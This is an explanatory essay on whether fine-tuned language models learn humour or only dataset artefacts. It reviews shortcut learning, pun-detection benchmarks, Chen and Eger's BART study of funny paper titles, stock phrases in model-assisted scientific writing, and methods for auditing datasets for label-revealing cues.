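# Do fine-tuned language models learn concepts such as humour, or only the patterns of their training data?

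## What it would mean for a model to learn humour

Computational humour is the part of natural language processing that deals with recognising, explaining and writing jokes. Most recent work uses language models, programs that learn statistical regularities from text and use them to continue, classify or rewrite other text. A common way to train such a model on humour is to give it examples that people have marked as funny or not funny and adjust it until its output matches those labels. The model may then separate funny texts from serious ones quite well, but it can still be unclear what it has learned. It may have learned something about why the texts are funny, or only that the funny examples in that collection happened to share an opening phrase or use many question marks.

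Chen and Eger (2022), in *Transformers Go for the LOLs*, studied humorous titles for scientific papers and concluded that their models often learned "dataset artefacts" of humour. These are features that predict the label in one dataset because of how that dataset was made, not because of what the label means.

### Training and scoring

Training usually has two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict missing or following words in a very large body of text. It learns grammar and many facts this way, and is exposed to a lot of humour because the text contains many jokes. In fine-tuning, developers train the same model further on a much smaller set of examples of one task or style. Chen and Eger had 32,952 pairs of abstracts and titles for this purpose, but humour labels for only 2,638 titles. They treated the task as a sequence-to-sequence problem, in which a model takes in one text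 (the abstract) and produces another (the title). A classifier has the simpler task of assigning a label to a text.

Classifiers are also easier to score, usually by precision, recall and F1. An invented classifier, for example, might have learned a single rule, that a title is funny if it opens with "Don't". Its test set holds 1,000 titles, 100 of them funny. It flags 90 titles, of which 80 are funny and 10 are serious. Precision is the share of flagged titles that are funny, here 80/90 or 0.89. Recall is the share of funny titles that the classifier flags, here 80/100 or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), which comes to 0.84. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower figure, so high recall cannot fully make up for poor precision. Plain accuracy would be 97 per cent, but a program that never flagged anything would still reach 90 per cent.

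### Overfitting and shortcut learning

The rule has nothing to do with humour, but its F1 of 0.84 looks respectable because the test titles come from the same source as the training titles and share their patterns of wording. Suppose the classifier is then tested on 1,000 titles from another field, again with 100 funny ones. Only five of the funny titles open with "Don't", and so do 15 serious titles that offer practical advice. Precision falls to 0.25, recall to 0.05 and F1 to 0.08.

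The "Don't" classifier's failure is different from classical overfitting, though people often call it that. A model that had memorised its training titles word for word would label those titles perfectly but do badly on any new title, even one from the same source. An in-distribution test, which uses unseen examples from the source of the training data, would reveal this. The "Don't" classifier passes that test, so detecting its failure requires an out-of-distribution test, which uses examples from another source or examples built differently.

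In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) sort possible decision rules into successively smaller sets. Only some rules fit the training data. Some of those also work on new data from the same source, and the rest are overfitted. Of the rules that work on new data, only some keep working when the data change systematically. The others are shortcuts, which are rules that a model has learned from an artefact in the training data and that fail where the artefact is absent or misleading.

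Their toy example is a small network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. All three also give the right answers on new pictures with the same layout, so testing on those wouldn't show which rule the network had learned. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, the network's accuracy fell to chance, so it had been using position.

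Geirhos and colleagues give several reasons why a network would rely on position and ignore shape. The usual training objective for classifiers does little to make a network learn more once a simple predictor works, and the standard optimisation method tends to find simple functions. More data of the same kind does not reliably help, because the added examples usually contain the same artefact.

Their paper predates the current generation of language models, so scale may have since solved the problem. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, give some reason to doubt that. They trained models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on invented biographies in which a surname hinted at other facts about the person. When the hint was strong, recall of the true facts got worse, even in the larger models. They also tested much bigger models, including GPT-5, and found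 that these were more confident when the names in a question and its answer often appear together in Wikipedia, even when the answer was wrong. These experiments tested facts, not jokes, and the evidence on the bigger models is indirect because nobody outside the companies can vary their training data.

A model that uses a shortcut does generalise, but not in the direction that people intended. The "Don't" rule extends to every text that opens with "Don't", including a notice to passengers not to lean on the doors. Geirhos and colleagues describe image classifiers that labelled abstract patterns as guitars with high certainty.

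### What there is to learn

Geirhos and colleagues say that a good out-of-distribution test needs a well-defined intended solution. When the task is to tell stars from moons, the intended solution is to use shape. Humour is harder to test this way because nobody can write down the rule that separates funny texts from unfunny ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Humor* reports little consensus on what humour is after some 2,500 years of discussion.

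Incongruity theory holds that amusement comes from perceiving something that violates our mental patterns and expectations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor* calls it the dominant theory of humour in both philosophy and psychology. But violated expectations can also produce fear or disgust, so incongruity alone is not enough to make something funny. A model that detected incongruity perfectly would flag horror stories and typing errors as well as jokes.

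Some psychologists therefore add a further step, in which the listener resolves the incongruity. The encyclopedia's example is Mae West's remark that marriage is a great institution, but that she is not ready for an institution. The second "institution" does not fit until the listener notices that the word has another meaning, and then the sentence makes a kind of sense. Other theorists reply that this describes only some humour. It describes puns rather well, and puns are easier to formalise than most other jokes, which helps explain why so many of the experiments use them.

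Without an agreed rule, researchers rely on people's judgements. Chen and Eger gave their two annotators no guidelines and asked them to use their own intuition, reasoning that humour varies with the person, the culture and even gender. Song, Gao and colleagues (2025) likewise observe in their survey, *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding*, that subjective language tasks often have no single correct answer.

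The usual measure of how far two annotators agree is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Chen and Eger report a kappa of about 0.65, which they call decent.

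A hypothetical example shows what a figure of that size can mean. Two annotators each label 10 of 100 titles as funny. They agree on seven funny titles and 87 serious ones, so p_o is 0.94. Expected chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, which gives a kappa of 0.67. Yet they agree on only seven of the 13 titles that at least one of them found funny. A model that reproduced the second annotator's taste perfectly would get an F1 of only 0.70 against the first annotator's labels. A middling score on humour labels may therefore reflect a difference in taste rather than reliance on a shortcut. But if both annotators favour titles that open with "Don't", the labels already contain that artefact, and high agreement will not reveal it.

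### When the formula is part of the joke

So far the artefact has been separate from the joke, since "Don't" has nothing to do with what makes a title funny. In real humour the two are often harder to separate. Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025), in *Pun Unintended*, discuss the line "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest". Collections of puns often repeat this formula with different professions, so a model that associates "Old … never die, they just …" with puns has learned a real regularity. The formula also contributes to the joke. It recalls the saying about old soldiers who just fade away, so the reader expects a similar ending and gets a banking term.

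The formula is therefore legitimate evidence of a joke, rather than an artefact that a model should ignore. People use it too, since anyone who hears "Doctor, doctor" expects a joke and is usually right. The formula becomes a shortcut when a model classifies a text as humorous because it contains the formula, even though it contains no joke.

For puns it is possible to say fairly exactly what "no joke in it" means. Zangari and Marcuzzo describe a pun as a word that carries two senses (or calls up a similar-sounding word with another sense), where the context supports both. "Bankers" supports the financial sense of "interest", and "lose" supports the sense of curiosity. Replace the bankers with gardeners and only one sense is left. That makes it possible to vary the formula and the joke separately, as in these invented sentences:

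| Text | Stock formula | Both senses supported | Answer from the formula alone | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old bankers never die, they just lose interest. | yes | yes | pun | pun |
| Old gardeners never die, they just lose interest. | yes | no | pun | no pun |
| The banker retired because he was losing interest. | no | yes | no pun | pun |
| The gardener retired because he was losing interest. | no | no | no pun | no pun |

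Only the two middle rows can distinguish a model that relies on the formula from one that responds to the pun. A dataset made up mostly of examples from the top and bottom rows rewards both equally, and ordinary collections of puns are much like this. If every text in a test contains the formula but only half are puns, a model that relies on the formula will label every text a pun, giving it a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. Zangari and Marcuzzo interpret high recall with low precision as a sign that a model relies on the formula.

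The jokes are less clear-cut than their classification in the table. The one about the banker who retires is a weak pun, partly because it no longer follows the formula, and some readers may smile at the one about the gardeners just because the pattern is familiar. It is easier to establish whether a text contains a pun than whether it is funny, and a result about puns does not automatically apply to humour in general.

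### What would count as evidence

Here, a generalisable concept of humour means a learned distinction that still gives right answers when the source, format and wording change. The model does not need to be amused or have anything like a human sense of humour.

One possible sign that a model has learned humour is transfer, meaning good performance on a dataset or a kind of humour that was not in the fine-tuning data. Zangari and Marcuzzo fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, on a standard collection of puns. It reached an F1 of 92.5 per cent on unseen texts from that collection, but only 64.0 and 65.7 on two other sets. Half of the texts in each of those sets are puns, so a program that always answered "pun" would score 66.7, slightly more than the fine-tuned model. The drop may not be due only to the new sources of puns, because the non-puns in these sets were altered puns,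 which are harder to tell from real ones. Good transfer results would also need careful interpretation, because two datasets can share an artefact, especially if both draw on the same joke websites.

A second kind of evidence is sensitivity to the words a joke depends on. The natural way to test this is with a minimal pair, two texts that differ in as few words as possible, only one of which has the property. Zangari and Marcuzzo give the example of old squirrels who never die but "just go nuts", against squirrels who "just go crazy". A model that has learned what a pun is should give different answers for the two.

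The model should also keep its answer when an edit does not affect the joke, such as changing "old" to "elderly" or an exclamation mark to a full stop. A test needs edits that change the joke as well as edits that don't, because a model that changed its answer every time would pass if the test used only the first kind, and one that never changed its answer would pass if it used only the second. Geirhos and colleagues make the related point that a model is often right to ignore some of the evidence, as when an object recogniser ignores an object's position in the picture. The problem comes when it ignores most of what a person would rely on.

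Researchers can also run an easier check, called a partial-input baseline, which tests the dataset more than the model. They show a model only part of each text to see whether it can guess the label without the part that should matter. If "Old bankers never die" is enough for a model to answer "pun" correctly, before any mention of interest, then a high score on the full sentence is weak evidence that a model has understood the pun. The model may still have understood it, since it can use more than the available shortcut.

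For the same reason, a model may learn partly a concept and partly an artefact. It may weigh the formula and the double meaning together and go wrong only where they conflict. It may also understand puns well and satire not at all. Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025), in *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, asked a range of models to explain 600 jokes of four types, from simple puns to topical jokes that depend on knowing about particular people and events. None of the models could reliably explain all four types adequately. This result does not show what fine-tuning adds, because the models had no special training for the task and explaining a joke is different from spotting one. But it suggests that "has the model learned humour?" is too coarse a question. It would be easier to answer how far, and in which respects, jokes can differ from a model's training examples before its answers stop being right.

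## Funny titles for scientific papers

Titles of scientific papers are convenient for studying this question because they are short and make sense on their own. Each one also comes with an abstract, so researchers can ask a model to write a new title from the abstract and compare it with the original. But funny titles are rare, and researchers had to collect them before they could train a model to write more.

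### Earlier collections

Shani, Borenstein and Shahaf (2021), in *How Did This Get Funded?!*, looked for candidates for the Ig Nobel prize, a satirical award for research that first makes people laugh and then makes them think. They started with the 211 past winners and added humorous papers from forums and blogs, for a total of 1,707. They then drew another 1,707 titles at random from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, as the serious half of their dataset.

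The best classifier, built on a language model pre-trained on scientific text, labelled 92 per cent of unseen titles correctly. Two simpler classifiers that only counted words reached 76 and 78 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so counting words was enough to achieve about two-thirds of the best classifier's improvement over guessing. Some of those words surely help make the titles funny, since "syrup" and "hula hooping" are odd things to find in a scientific title. Others may only reflect how the titles were chosen, because bloggers and prize committees had picked the funny ones, while the serious ones were a random sample. One of the classifiers learned that long titles tend to belong to serious papers, which helps it classify titles but requires little understanding of humour.

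The researchers then ran five classifiers over 630,000 papers and asked crowd workers to rate the 300 titles that each classifier ranked highest. They counted a paper as funny if at least one of five workers gave its topic three points out of five. By that lenient standard, 44 to 60 per cent of each classifier's top 50 counted as funny, as did 37 to 46 per cent of its top 300, compared with about 3 per cent of randomly chosen titles.

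Many of the mistakes were serious papers with jokey titles, such as "Reinforcement learning: The good, the bad and the ugly?". These made up 8 to 28 per cent of the top 300, depending on the classifier. Shani and colleagues wanted funny research, but the classifiers also responded to funny titles. In a trial run, the crowd workers had made the same mistake until the researchers asked them about the title and the topic separately.

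In *If this title is funny, will you cite me?*, Heard, Cull and White (2023) had ten people score every title that nine ecology and evolution journals published in 2000 and 2001, from zero (completely serious) to six (extremely funny). Of the 2,439 titles, only 414 got more than zero from anyone, and only one, "Nice Snake, Shame About the Legs", got more than zero from all ten people. The scorers were told to judge whether the authors were trying to be funny, which should be easier to agree on than whether they succeeded, but the average kappa across pairs of scorers was still only 0.34.

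Chen and Eger cite Heard and colleagues' finding that funny titles attract more citations as a reason to generate them. In the published results, this holds only after a correction for each paper's importance, which Heard and colleagues estimated from how often the authors later cited the paper themselves. Without the correction, total citations fell by about 4 per cent for each extra point of humour.

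### How Chen and Eger labelled their titles

Chen and Eger wanted funny titles for papers in natural language processing (NLP) and machine learning, so they could not use either of these collections. They released their study in 2022 and published a later version in November 2023 at Eval4NLP, a workshop on evaluating language systems. They took an existing collection of abstracts and titles and kept main-conference papers from after 2000 with abstracts under 400 words. This left the 32,952 pairs, about half from each field. All date from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT.

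The two annotators, both co-authors of the study, first sorted the same 230 titles into not funny, medium funny and funny. Their kappa was 0.397, which they considered bad. They discussed their disagreements, labelled another 300 titles and reached 0.650. Such a discussion can raise agreement by clearing up misunderstandings, but also by giving both annotators the same rule of thumb. If one persuades the other that alliteration counts as humour, they will agree more often, and every alliterative title in the dataset will be labelled funny.

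After labelling 600 more titles each, Chen and Eger had 1,730 titles, of which 21 were funny and 106 medium funny. A classifier trained on all of them could be right most of the time by calling every title serious. They therefore trained 11 classifiers, each on 100 titles from the two funny classes and 200 serious ones. Each classifier gave a title 0, 1 or 2 points, and a title counted as medium funny if its total was 7 to 15 and as funny if it was 16 or more. On 315 newly annotated titles, the combined classifier had an F1 score (averaged over the three classes) of 62.4 per cent, compared with an average of 57.6 per cent for the individual classifiers.

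They then used this classifier to rank the whole collection and find more funny titles. The annotators labelled the top 396 and found 300 of them funny or medium funny, which is 76 per cent, compared with 7 per cent in the first batch. This was an efficient way to find rare examples, but it selected titles for their resemblance to ones that the annotators had already found funny. Titles selected this way made up more than half of the 548 in the enlarged set's two funny classes. If the first batch included several funny titles that opened with "Don't", the classifier would tend to bring in more of them.

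Chen and Eger retrained the 11 classifiers on the enlarged set and tested them on a final 197 annotated titles, bringing the total number of annotated titles to 2,638. The combined classifier had an F1 of only 57.7 per cent with three classes but 88.1 per cent with two, so they merged funny and medium funny. Of the 548 titles in the merged class, 492 were only medium funny. Many medium funny titles rely on a playful abbreviation, such as "CPR: Classifier-Projection Regularization for Continual Learning". The label "funny" in this dataset therefore mostly means "mildly playful", which often shows in surface features such as an odd acronym before a colon.

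The classifier labelled all the remaining titles. The training set contained 1,011 funny titles and 30,741 others. Chen and Eger set aside two more groups of 600 titles, each with 200 funny ones, and used one to choose between versions of the model and the other for testing. They put all the human-labelled titles in the training set, so every label in the test set came from the classifier.

### Training the title generator

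The generator was BART, a sequence-to-sequence model that its developers pre-trained by damaging passages of text and having it restore them. Chen and Eger used a version with 400 million parameters, already fine-tuned on one-sentence summaries. It had been the best of six models in an earlier part of the study that did not involve humour, in which 15 people read 230 abstracts and picked the two best and two worst of six titles for each. BART's titles scored 0.197 on average, slightly better than the 0.181 for titles written by humans.

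The annotators chose human titles as among the best more often than any single system's, but they also chose them as among the worst more often than BART's. Chen and Eger found that the rejected human titles often contained words that do not appear in the abstract, so readers may have assumed that a model had made something up. Jokes nearly always bring in a word or phrase from elsewhere, so annotators who penalise unfamiliar words will tend to mark down funny titles, whether a person or a model wrote them.

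Chen and Eger put a 1 before each abstract whose title was funny and a 0 before the others, then fine-tuned BART to produce the titles. The model should then write a funny title for any abstract that follows a 1. In early trials, it tended to produce the same title with either digit. This is not surprising, since each abstract in the training data had only one title, which could be predicted fairly well from the abstract alone.

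They dealt with this by having BART write a second title for each training abstract, with the digit reversed. They kept a new title only if the humour classifier gave it the intended label, and they threw out funny titles containing very frequent word sequences to increase variety. They then trained BART further on 15,474 examples, half of them with titles it had written, so that each abstract appeared once with a funny title and once with a serious one.

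The extra training worked well by the classifier's count. The classifier labelled as funny 40.2 per cent of the titles that BART wrote after a 1 before the training, and 77.8 per cent, or about 467 out of 600, afterwards. The share of serious titles with the right label hardly changed, falling from 94.5 to 93.6 per cent. BART still wrote identical titles for both digits in 4.7 per cent of cases, down from 6.5 per cent.

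### What the human judges preferred

Five annotators then ranked titles for 100 abstracts from the test set. For each abstract they saw the original title and four titles from BART, which had generated one funny and one serious title before the extra training and one of each after it. They ranked the five titles once for humour and once for general quality, with 1 as the best rank and ties allowed. For half of the abstracts, the classifier had labelled the original title funny.

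A second experiment compared BART with ChatGPT on 100 abstracts from EMNLP 2022, a large NLP conference. Chen and Eger chose these abstracts because they could not have been in ChatGPT's training data. They asked ChatGPT for one funny and one serious title per abstract, without giving it examples. For this comparison, they used BART without the extra training. The table shows the average ranks of the titles meant to be funny and of the original titles.

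| Abstracts | Title by | Humour rank | Quality rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with a funny original title | Human authors | 1.51 | 2.86 |
| 50 with a funny original title | BART | 1.94 | 2.70 |
| 50 with a funny original title | BART after extra training | 1.58 | 2.97 |
| 100 from EMNLP 2022 | Human authors | 2.53 | 2.85 |
| 100 from EMNLP 2022 | BART | 1.86 | 2.74 |
| 100 from EMNLP 2022 | ChatGPT | 1.41 | 3.62 |

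Human authors did slightly better on humour in the first experiment. The difference between 1.51 and 1.58 is tiny for 50 abstracts, and it seems too small to give much support to the paper's conclusion that its systems "clearly underperform relative to humans". The second experiment can't settle the question, because its human titles were the papers' original ones, and most of those were probably not meant to be funny.

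In both experiments, the funnier system had the worse quality rank. BART's extra training improved its humour rank by 0.36 and worsened its quality rank by 0.27. ChatGPT was funnier than BART (1.41 against 1.86) but worse on quality (3.62 against 2.74). The worse quality ranks must be partly due to jokes that did not suit the paper, which Chen and Eger say both models often made. They may also be partly due to the bias against words from outside the abstract. The quality ranks are also less reliable than the humour ranks. On ten abstracts that all five annotators ranked in the first experiment, the average correlation between two annotators was 0.78 for humour and 0.33 for quality.

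A rank also does not show how funny a title is. The paper lists ten BART titles that ranked high for humour, and one of them is "Stochastic Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers Revisited: Faster Rates and Better Algorithms". It presumably ranked high because the other four titles for that abstract were even less funny.

The ranks are also of little use as a guide to what current models can do, because the systems are old. The ChatGPT titles came from the first releases, between November 2022 and January 2023. In a small follow-up with a version from June 2023, the newer version did worse, and annotators preferred the older version's funny title in 18 of 20 cases.

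### The repeated openings

When Chen and Eger read through BART's funny titles, they found the same openings again and again. They concluded that BART "overfits to data artefacts" and "does not properly learn a generalizable notion of humor". They give four examples, which begin as follows:

- "What's in a Semantic Model?"
- "Don't paraphrase unless you know what you are talking about"
- "Don't Transliterate, Use Context!"
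- "Reading Between the Lines"

The first of these is a formula that human authors use too. Both annotators found the human title "What's in a name? In some languages, grammatical gender" at least medium funny. Its joke is that it takes Juliet's question literally and answers it. BART's version follows the question with a comparison of two methods for finding topics in text. This doesn't answer the question, so the title uses the formula without making the joke, much like the line about old gardeners who lose interest.

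"Don't Transliterate, Use Context!" has a more serious problem, because it recommends only one of the two methods that the paper combines. The paper's own title is "Integrating context and transliteration to mine new word translations from comparable corpora". BART seems to have taken the two methods from the abstract and put them into a formula that rejects one thing and recommends another. This is better evidence for Chen and Eger's conclusion than the repetition is, because BART kept to the formula even though this contradicted the paper.

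The other two examples are less damaging. BART generated the title "Reading Between the Lines" for a paper about summarising speech without first transcribing it. There are no lines to read, so the phrase fits rather well, and readers might have given a human author credit for it. For the same abstract, one of the BART systems produced "Don't Do the ASR, Use Acoustic Patterns!" (automatic speech recognition). This has the same form as the transliteration title, but it is accurate, because according to the abstract the method works without speech recognition. This title came first for humour in the sample ranking that Chen and Eger reproduce.

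Chen and Eger thought that ChatGPT's jokes did not match the style of humour in scientific papers, and attributed this to a lack of fine-tuning. One of its titles begins "OREO-LM: The Creamy, Crunchy, and Smart Way". But ChatGPT's humour was also formulaic. In four of the five titles listed for high humour and low quality, it stated outright that they were funny, using the words "humorous", "hilarious", "lighthearted" and "whimsical". Since ChatGPT was not trained on this dataset, fine-tuning on a small set of labelled jokes can't be the only cause of formulaic humour.

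### How far the evidence goes

The claim about artefacts rests on this reading of the output and the four examples. Chen and Eger do not report how many of BART's titles used each opening, or how often those openings occur in the training data. Their filter for frequent word sequences suggests they noticed the repetition early, but they do not list the sequences or say how many titles the filter removed.

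A very rough count of the paper's own examples fits the claim that BART greatly overused the opening "Don't". Apart from four titles that illustrate artefacts, the paper lists ten funny titles by BART, selected for their humour and quality ranks and not for their openings. Four of them begin with "Don't". The paper also lists more than 30 human titles that annotators found funny or medium funny, and none begins that way. But the authors picked the examples by hand, and ten titles are a very small sample.

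Human authors also borrow familiar phrases for their titles, as in "Don't give me the details, just the summary!" by Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), which introduced the dataset of one-sentence summaries that this version of BART had learned from. Borrowed phrases are common in other fields too. The titles with high humour scores in the ecology study included "Some Like it Hot" and "The Competition-Colonization Trade-off is Dead; Long Live the Competition-Colonization Trade-off". *Science Spoofs, Physics Pranks and Astronomical Antics* (2021) describes joking as an established habit among physicists and mentions many amusing preprint titles that became much duller when the papers were published in journals. A model that had learned perfectly how scientists joke would therefore also use stock phrases.

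It matters whether BART used openings such as "Don't" more often than people do, and whether they suited the paper less well. The first question could have been settled by counting these openings in the funny training titles, the human funny titles in the test set, and BART's 600 attempts at funny titles. Suppose, with invented figures, that 4 per cent of the human titles in both sets begin with "Don't". BART would only be following a convention if 4 per cent of its titles did too, but if 30 per cent did, it would have made an occasional device its standard way of being funny.

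Even the higher figure would need careful interpretation. Chen and Eger used beam search to produce titles in the first part of the study, and probably used it for the humorous ones too. Beam search looks for the most probable complete outputs, so it exaggerates whatever is most common. If "Don't" opened 4 per cent of funny titles and no other opening reached 3 per cent, a program that always took the likeliest first word would use "Don't" every time, even if it had learned all the other ways of being funny. Sampling titles at random according to the model's probabilities, and counting again, would separate what BART had learned from the effect of beam search.

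The second part of the question needs human judgement, but researchers could still count the judgements. Annotators could read each "Don't" title, whether by a person or by BART, next to its own abstract and another from the same subfield, without knowing which was which. If they could match the human titles to the right abstract from the joke itself, but BART's titles only from the technical words after the colon, then BART would have learned the opening but not how to connect it to the paper. The speech recognition title would pass this test, and the transliteration title would fail it.

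Another difficulty is that much of the study depends on one classifier. Chen and Eger used it to select 396 of the titles for annotation, to label most of the training data and all of the test data, and to choose which of BART's own titles to keep for the extra training. They also used its labels to pick the best version of the model and to score the result. If the classifier had learned to associate "Don't" with humour, each of these steps would have favoured titles containing it. The rise from 40.2 to 77.8 per cent shows that BART's titles came to match the classifier's labels much better, but does not by itself show that they became funnier.

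The human rankings are a partial check on this. The annotators, who did not use the classifier, also found BART's titles funnier after the extra training. Where the original title was funny, the average humour rank went from 1.94 to 1.58 (lower is funnier), and over all 100 abstracts it went from 1.79 to 1.43. The classifier's labels for human titles also seem mostly sound, since the originals it labelled funny had an average rank of 1.51, compared with 2.40 for the rest. So both the classifier and BART had picked up something that people recognise as humour, or at least as an attempt at it. Chen and Eger admit that without guidelines their annotators may not always have told humour apart from clickbait, and an emphatic "Don't" in a title could be either.

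The researchers could fairly easily have found out how much the classifier relied on openings. They could have deleted the first few words of the 467 or so successful titles and run the classifier again. If it still labelled "Use Context! Mining New Word Translations" as funny, the opening would not have mattered much. They could also have run a statistical test for words associated with one label, which would have shown how well "Don't" predicts the label in the training data.

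The experiments also don't justify the word "generalizable". Chen and Eger call the problem overfitting, but BART's titles for new abstracts matched the intended label most of the time, so it looks more like a shortcut. To show that, they would have needed to test the fine-tuned model out of distribution, for example on ecology abstracts. All of their abstracts came from NLP and machine learning, including the newer ones from EMNLP. Their examples make it plausible that BART relied heavily on a few formulas, but they don't show whether it also learned anything else about humour.

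### Stock phrases since ChatGPT

Any stock patterns in Chen and Eger's training titles came from people, because the titles are older than ChatGPT. Scientists have since begun to write with chat models on a large scale, so researchers can now measure stock patterns in model-assisted writing with far more data. Almost all of this research is about general models such as ChatGPT and ordinary scientific prose, not jokes or models fine-tuned on scientific text.

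Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, analysed more than 15 million biomedical abstracts. For each word, they extended its trend from 2021 and 2022 to estimate how many abstracts would have contained it in 2024 without chat models, and compared that with the actual number. "Delves" was 28 times as frequent as expected. Nearly all the words with unusual increases in 2024 were related to style, whereas during the pandemic nearly all had been related to content, such as "remdesivir". The researchers found 379 of these style words, two-thirds of them verbs, and used them to estimate that chat models had processed at least 13.5 per cent of that year's abstracts. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) applied the same method to engineering abstracts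 and estimated 15.3 per cent for 2024 and 26.9 per cent for 2025.

These estimates are low because a model-edited abstract need not contain any of the telltale words. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, partly correct for this. Let β be the share of texts written with the help of a model, p_h the share of human texts that contain a given word, and p_m the share of model-assisted texts that contain it. The share of all texts with the word is then

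q = (1 − β)p_h + βp_m

Nobody knows p_m, but it can't be more than 1, and from this it follows that

β ≥ (q − p_h) / (1 − p_h)

In December 2025, half of all biomedical abstracts contained the word "these", while the older trend predicted a third. The formula gives 0.17/0.67, so models must have had a part in at least a quarter of the abstracts. With larger sets of words, Holzwarth and colleagues put the figure at 68 per cent of abstracts and 89 per cent of full papers. Both figures include papers in which a model only polished a few sentences. They also depend on the assumption that people's own word choices followed the old trend, but people may have picked up words from chat models or started to avoid them.

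The same thing happens with whole phrases. *SciZoom* (2026) compared machine-learning abstracts from before and after the spread of language models and found 10.3 times as many uses of "existing methods often" in the later set. That set was 1.68 times as large, so the phrase became about six times as frequent. Words that express caution, such as "may" and "suggest", became 22.8 per cent less frequent. Machine learning is one of Chen and Eger's two fields, so a new collection of its abstracts would contain stock phrases that theirs did not.

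Two other studies link these changes to the models more directly by examining text known to have been written or revised by models. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that "enhance" became about three times as frequent in real papers over time, and more than six times as frequent in papers that the researchers had a model rewrite. *LLM or Human?* (2026) found that abstracts written or revised by models varied less in length than human ones and often used words like "novel" and "demonstrate".

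Evidently, general models often reuse the same phrases when they write about science, even without fine-tuning on a small labelled dataset, so it is less surprising that BART did too. But a model can reuse phrases and still get the content right. An abstract that begins with "existing methods often" may go on to describe the weaknesses of those methods well. Similarly, counting how often BART wrote "Don't" could show that it relied on a formula, but not that it had learned nothing else.

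There is much less evidence about models fine-tuned to write titles. Rehman, Sanyal and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Titles for Research Papers Using Language Models*, fine-tuned BART and three other models on pairs of abstracts and titles. The best, PEGASUS-large, did better on most measures than a fine-tuned model with 14 times as many parameters. They also tested the models, including some fine-tuned only on social science papers, on 1,000 papers from a conference that was not in the training data. Chen and Eger's humour experiments lack this kind of test on a new source. But the automatic measures mostly reward similarity to the original title, so a model could score well and still begin far too many titles in the same way. Rehman and colleagues used ChatGPT without fine-tuning to generate creative titles.

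Findings about abstracts may not apply to titles. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) tracked 86 features of style in several fields and compared how much their trends changed in titles and in abstracts. Of the 57 features it could measure in both for AI papers, only two changed more in titles. For medical preprints, about a quarter did. Short titles have little room for words like "additionally" or "comprehensive", so we would expect smaller changes in titles even if chat models wrote many of them.

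A repeat of Chen and Eger's study with titles from 2025 would be harder to interpret, because some of the supposedly human titles in the training data would come from chat models, and annotators could not be sure which. If the newly trained model still opened its funny titles in the same way, it might have learned the habit from scientists or from another model's imitation of them.

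## Checking a dataset for cues that give the answer away

Chen and Eger inferred the artefacts in their dataset from the titles that BART wrote. Researchers can also look for artefacts in the dataset itself, before they train a language model on it or trust anyone's score on it. The basic test is how well a method that plainly can't understand humour, such as counting words, predicts the labels. If that method predicts them well, a language model's high score on the same dataset is little evidence that the model understands humour.

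### Reading the weights of a word-count classifier

The quickest audit is to train a classifier on word counts and see which words it relies on. Logistic regression, a common choice, gives each word or short phrase j a weight w_j and computes

P(joke) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b + Σ w_j x_j

Here x_j is the number of times phrase j occurs in the text, and b is a constant. The classifier can't detect that a word has two meanings, but its weights are easy to interpret. A weight of 2 means that each occurrence of the phrase multiplies the odds of a joke by e², or about 7.4.

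Zangari and Marcuzzo audited the standard pun collection in this way, using phrases of one to four words as features. They ranked each phrase by the size of its weight multiplied by the difference between its frequency in puns and in other texts, then read the top 20. This last step takes some judgement. "She was only" and "daughter" came out as separate features but belong to the same formula ("She was only a horseman's daughter, but she didn't know how to say neigh"). They dropped "lot of", which also ranked high, because it occurred only eight times and did not look like a real pun formula.

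The final list has six stock patterns, including "Old … never die, they just", "Doctor, Doctor" and the name Tom. In the test part of the collection, 171 of the 173 texts that contain one of these patterns are puns. The patterns are a very strong cue, but they can't explain high scores by themselves. A program that labelled a text a pun only when it contained one of the six patterns would have a precision of 0.99, but it would find just 171 of the 773 puns, giving a recall of 0.22 and an F1 of 0.36.

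*What do Humor Classifiers Learn?* (Inácio, Gonçalo Oliveira and Wick-Pedro, 2023) reports a more serious case in a Portuguese dataset of 2,800 short texts, half of them humorous. The researchers fine-tuned a Portuguese version of BERT, an early language model from the same family as RoBERTa. It reached an F1 of 99.64 per cent, which means about two mistakes on a test set of 560 texts. Humour is reputed to be hard to recognise, so they were suspicious and looked at what their classifiers had learned.

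A classifier that only counted words and punctuation marks had already reached 96.4 per cent. Its most important feature was a full stop at the end of the text, which it treated as evidence against humour. It treated question marks and question words such as "what" and "which" as evidence for humour. Another classifier, which used only features that might be related to humour, such as ambiguous words, alliteration and unlikely combinations of words, reached 78.8 per cent.

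Inácio and colleagues examined 56 representative texts with SHAP, a method that estimates how far each part of a text pushed a model's output towards one label or the other. They needed it because the fine-tuned BERT model has no list of weights to read. The model classified 29 of the texts as not humorous, and all 29 ended with a full stop. In 27 of them, the full stop had pushed the output towards that label. Question words mostly pushed it towards "humorous". One text is a riddle-like question about what covers Antarctica, followed by the answer "Ice." The model classified it as not humorous with almost complete confidence. The model seems to have learned, roughly, that a question is a joke unless the text ends with a full stop.

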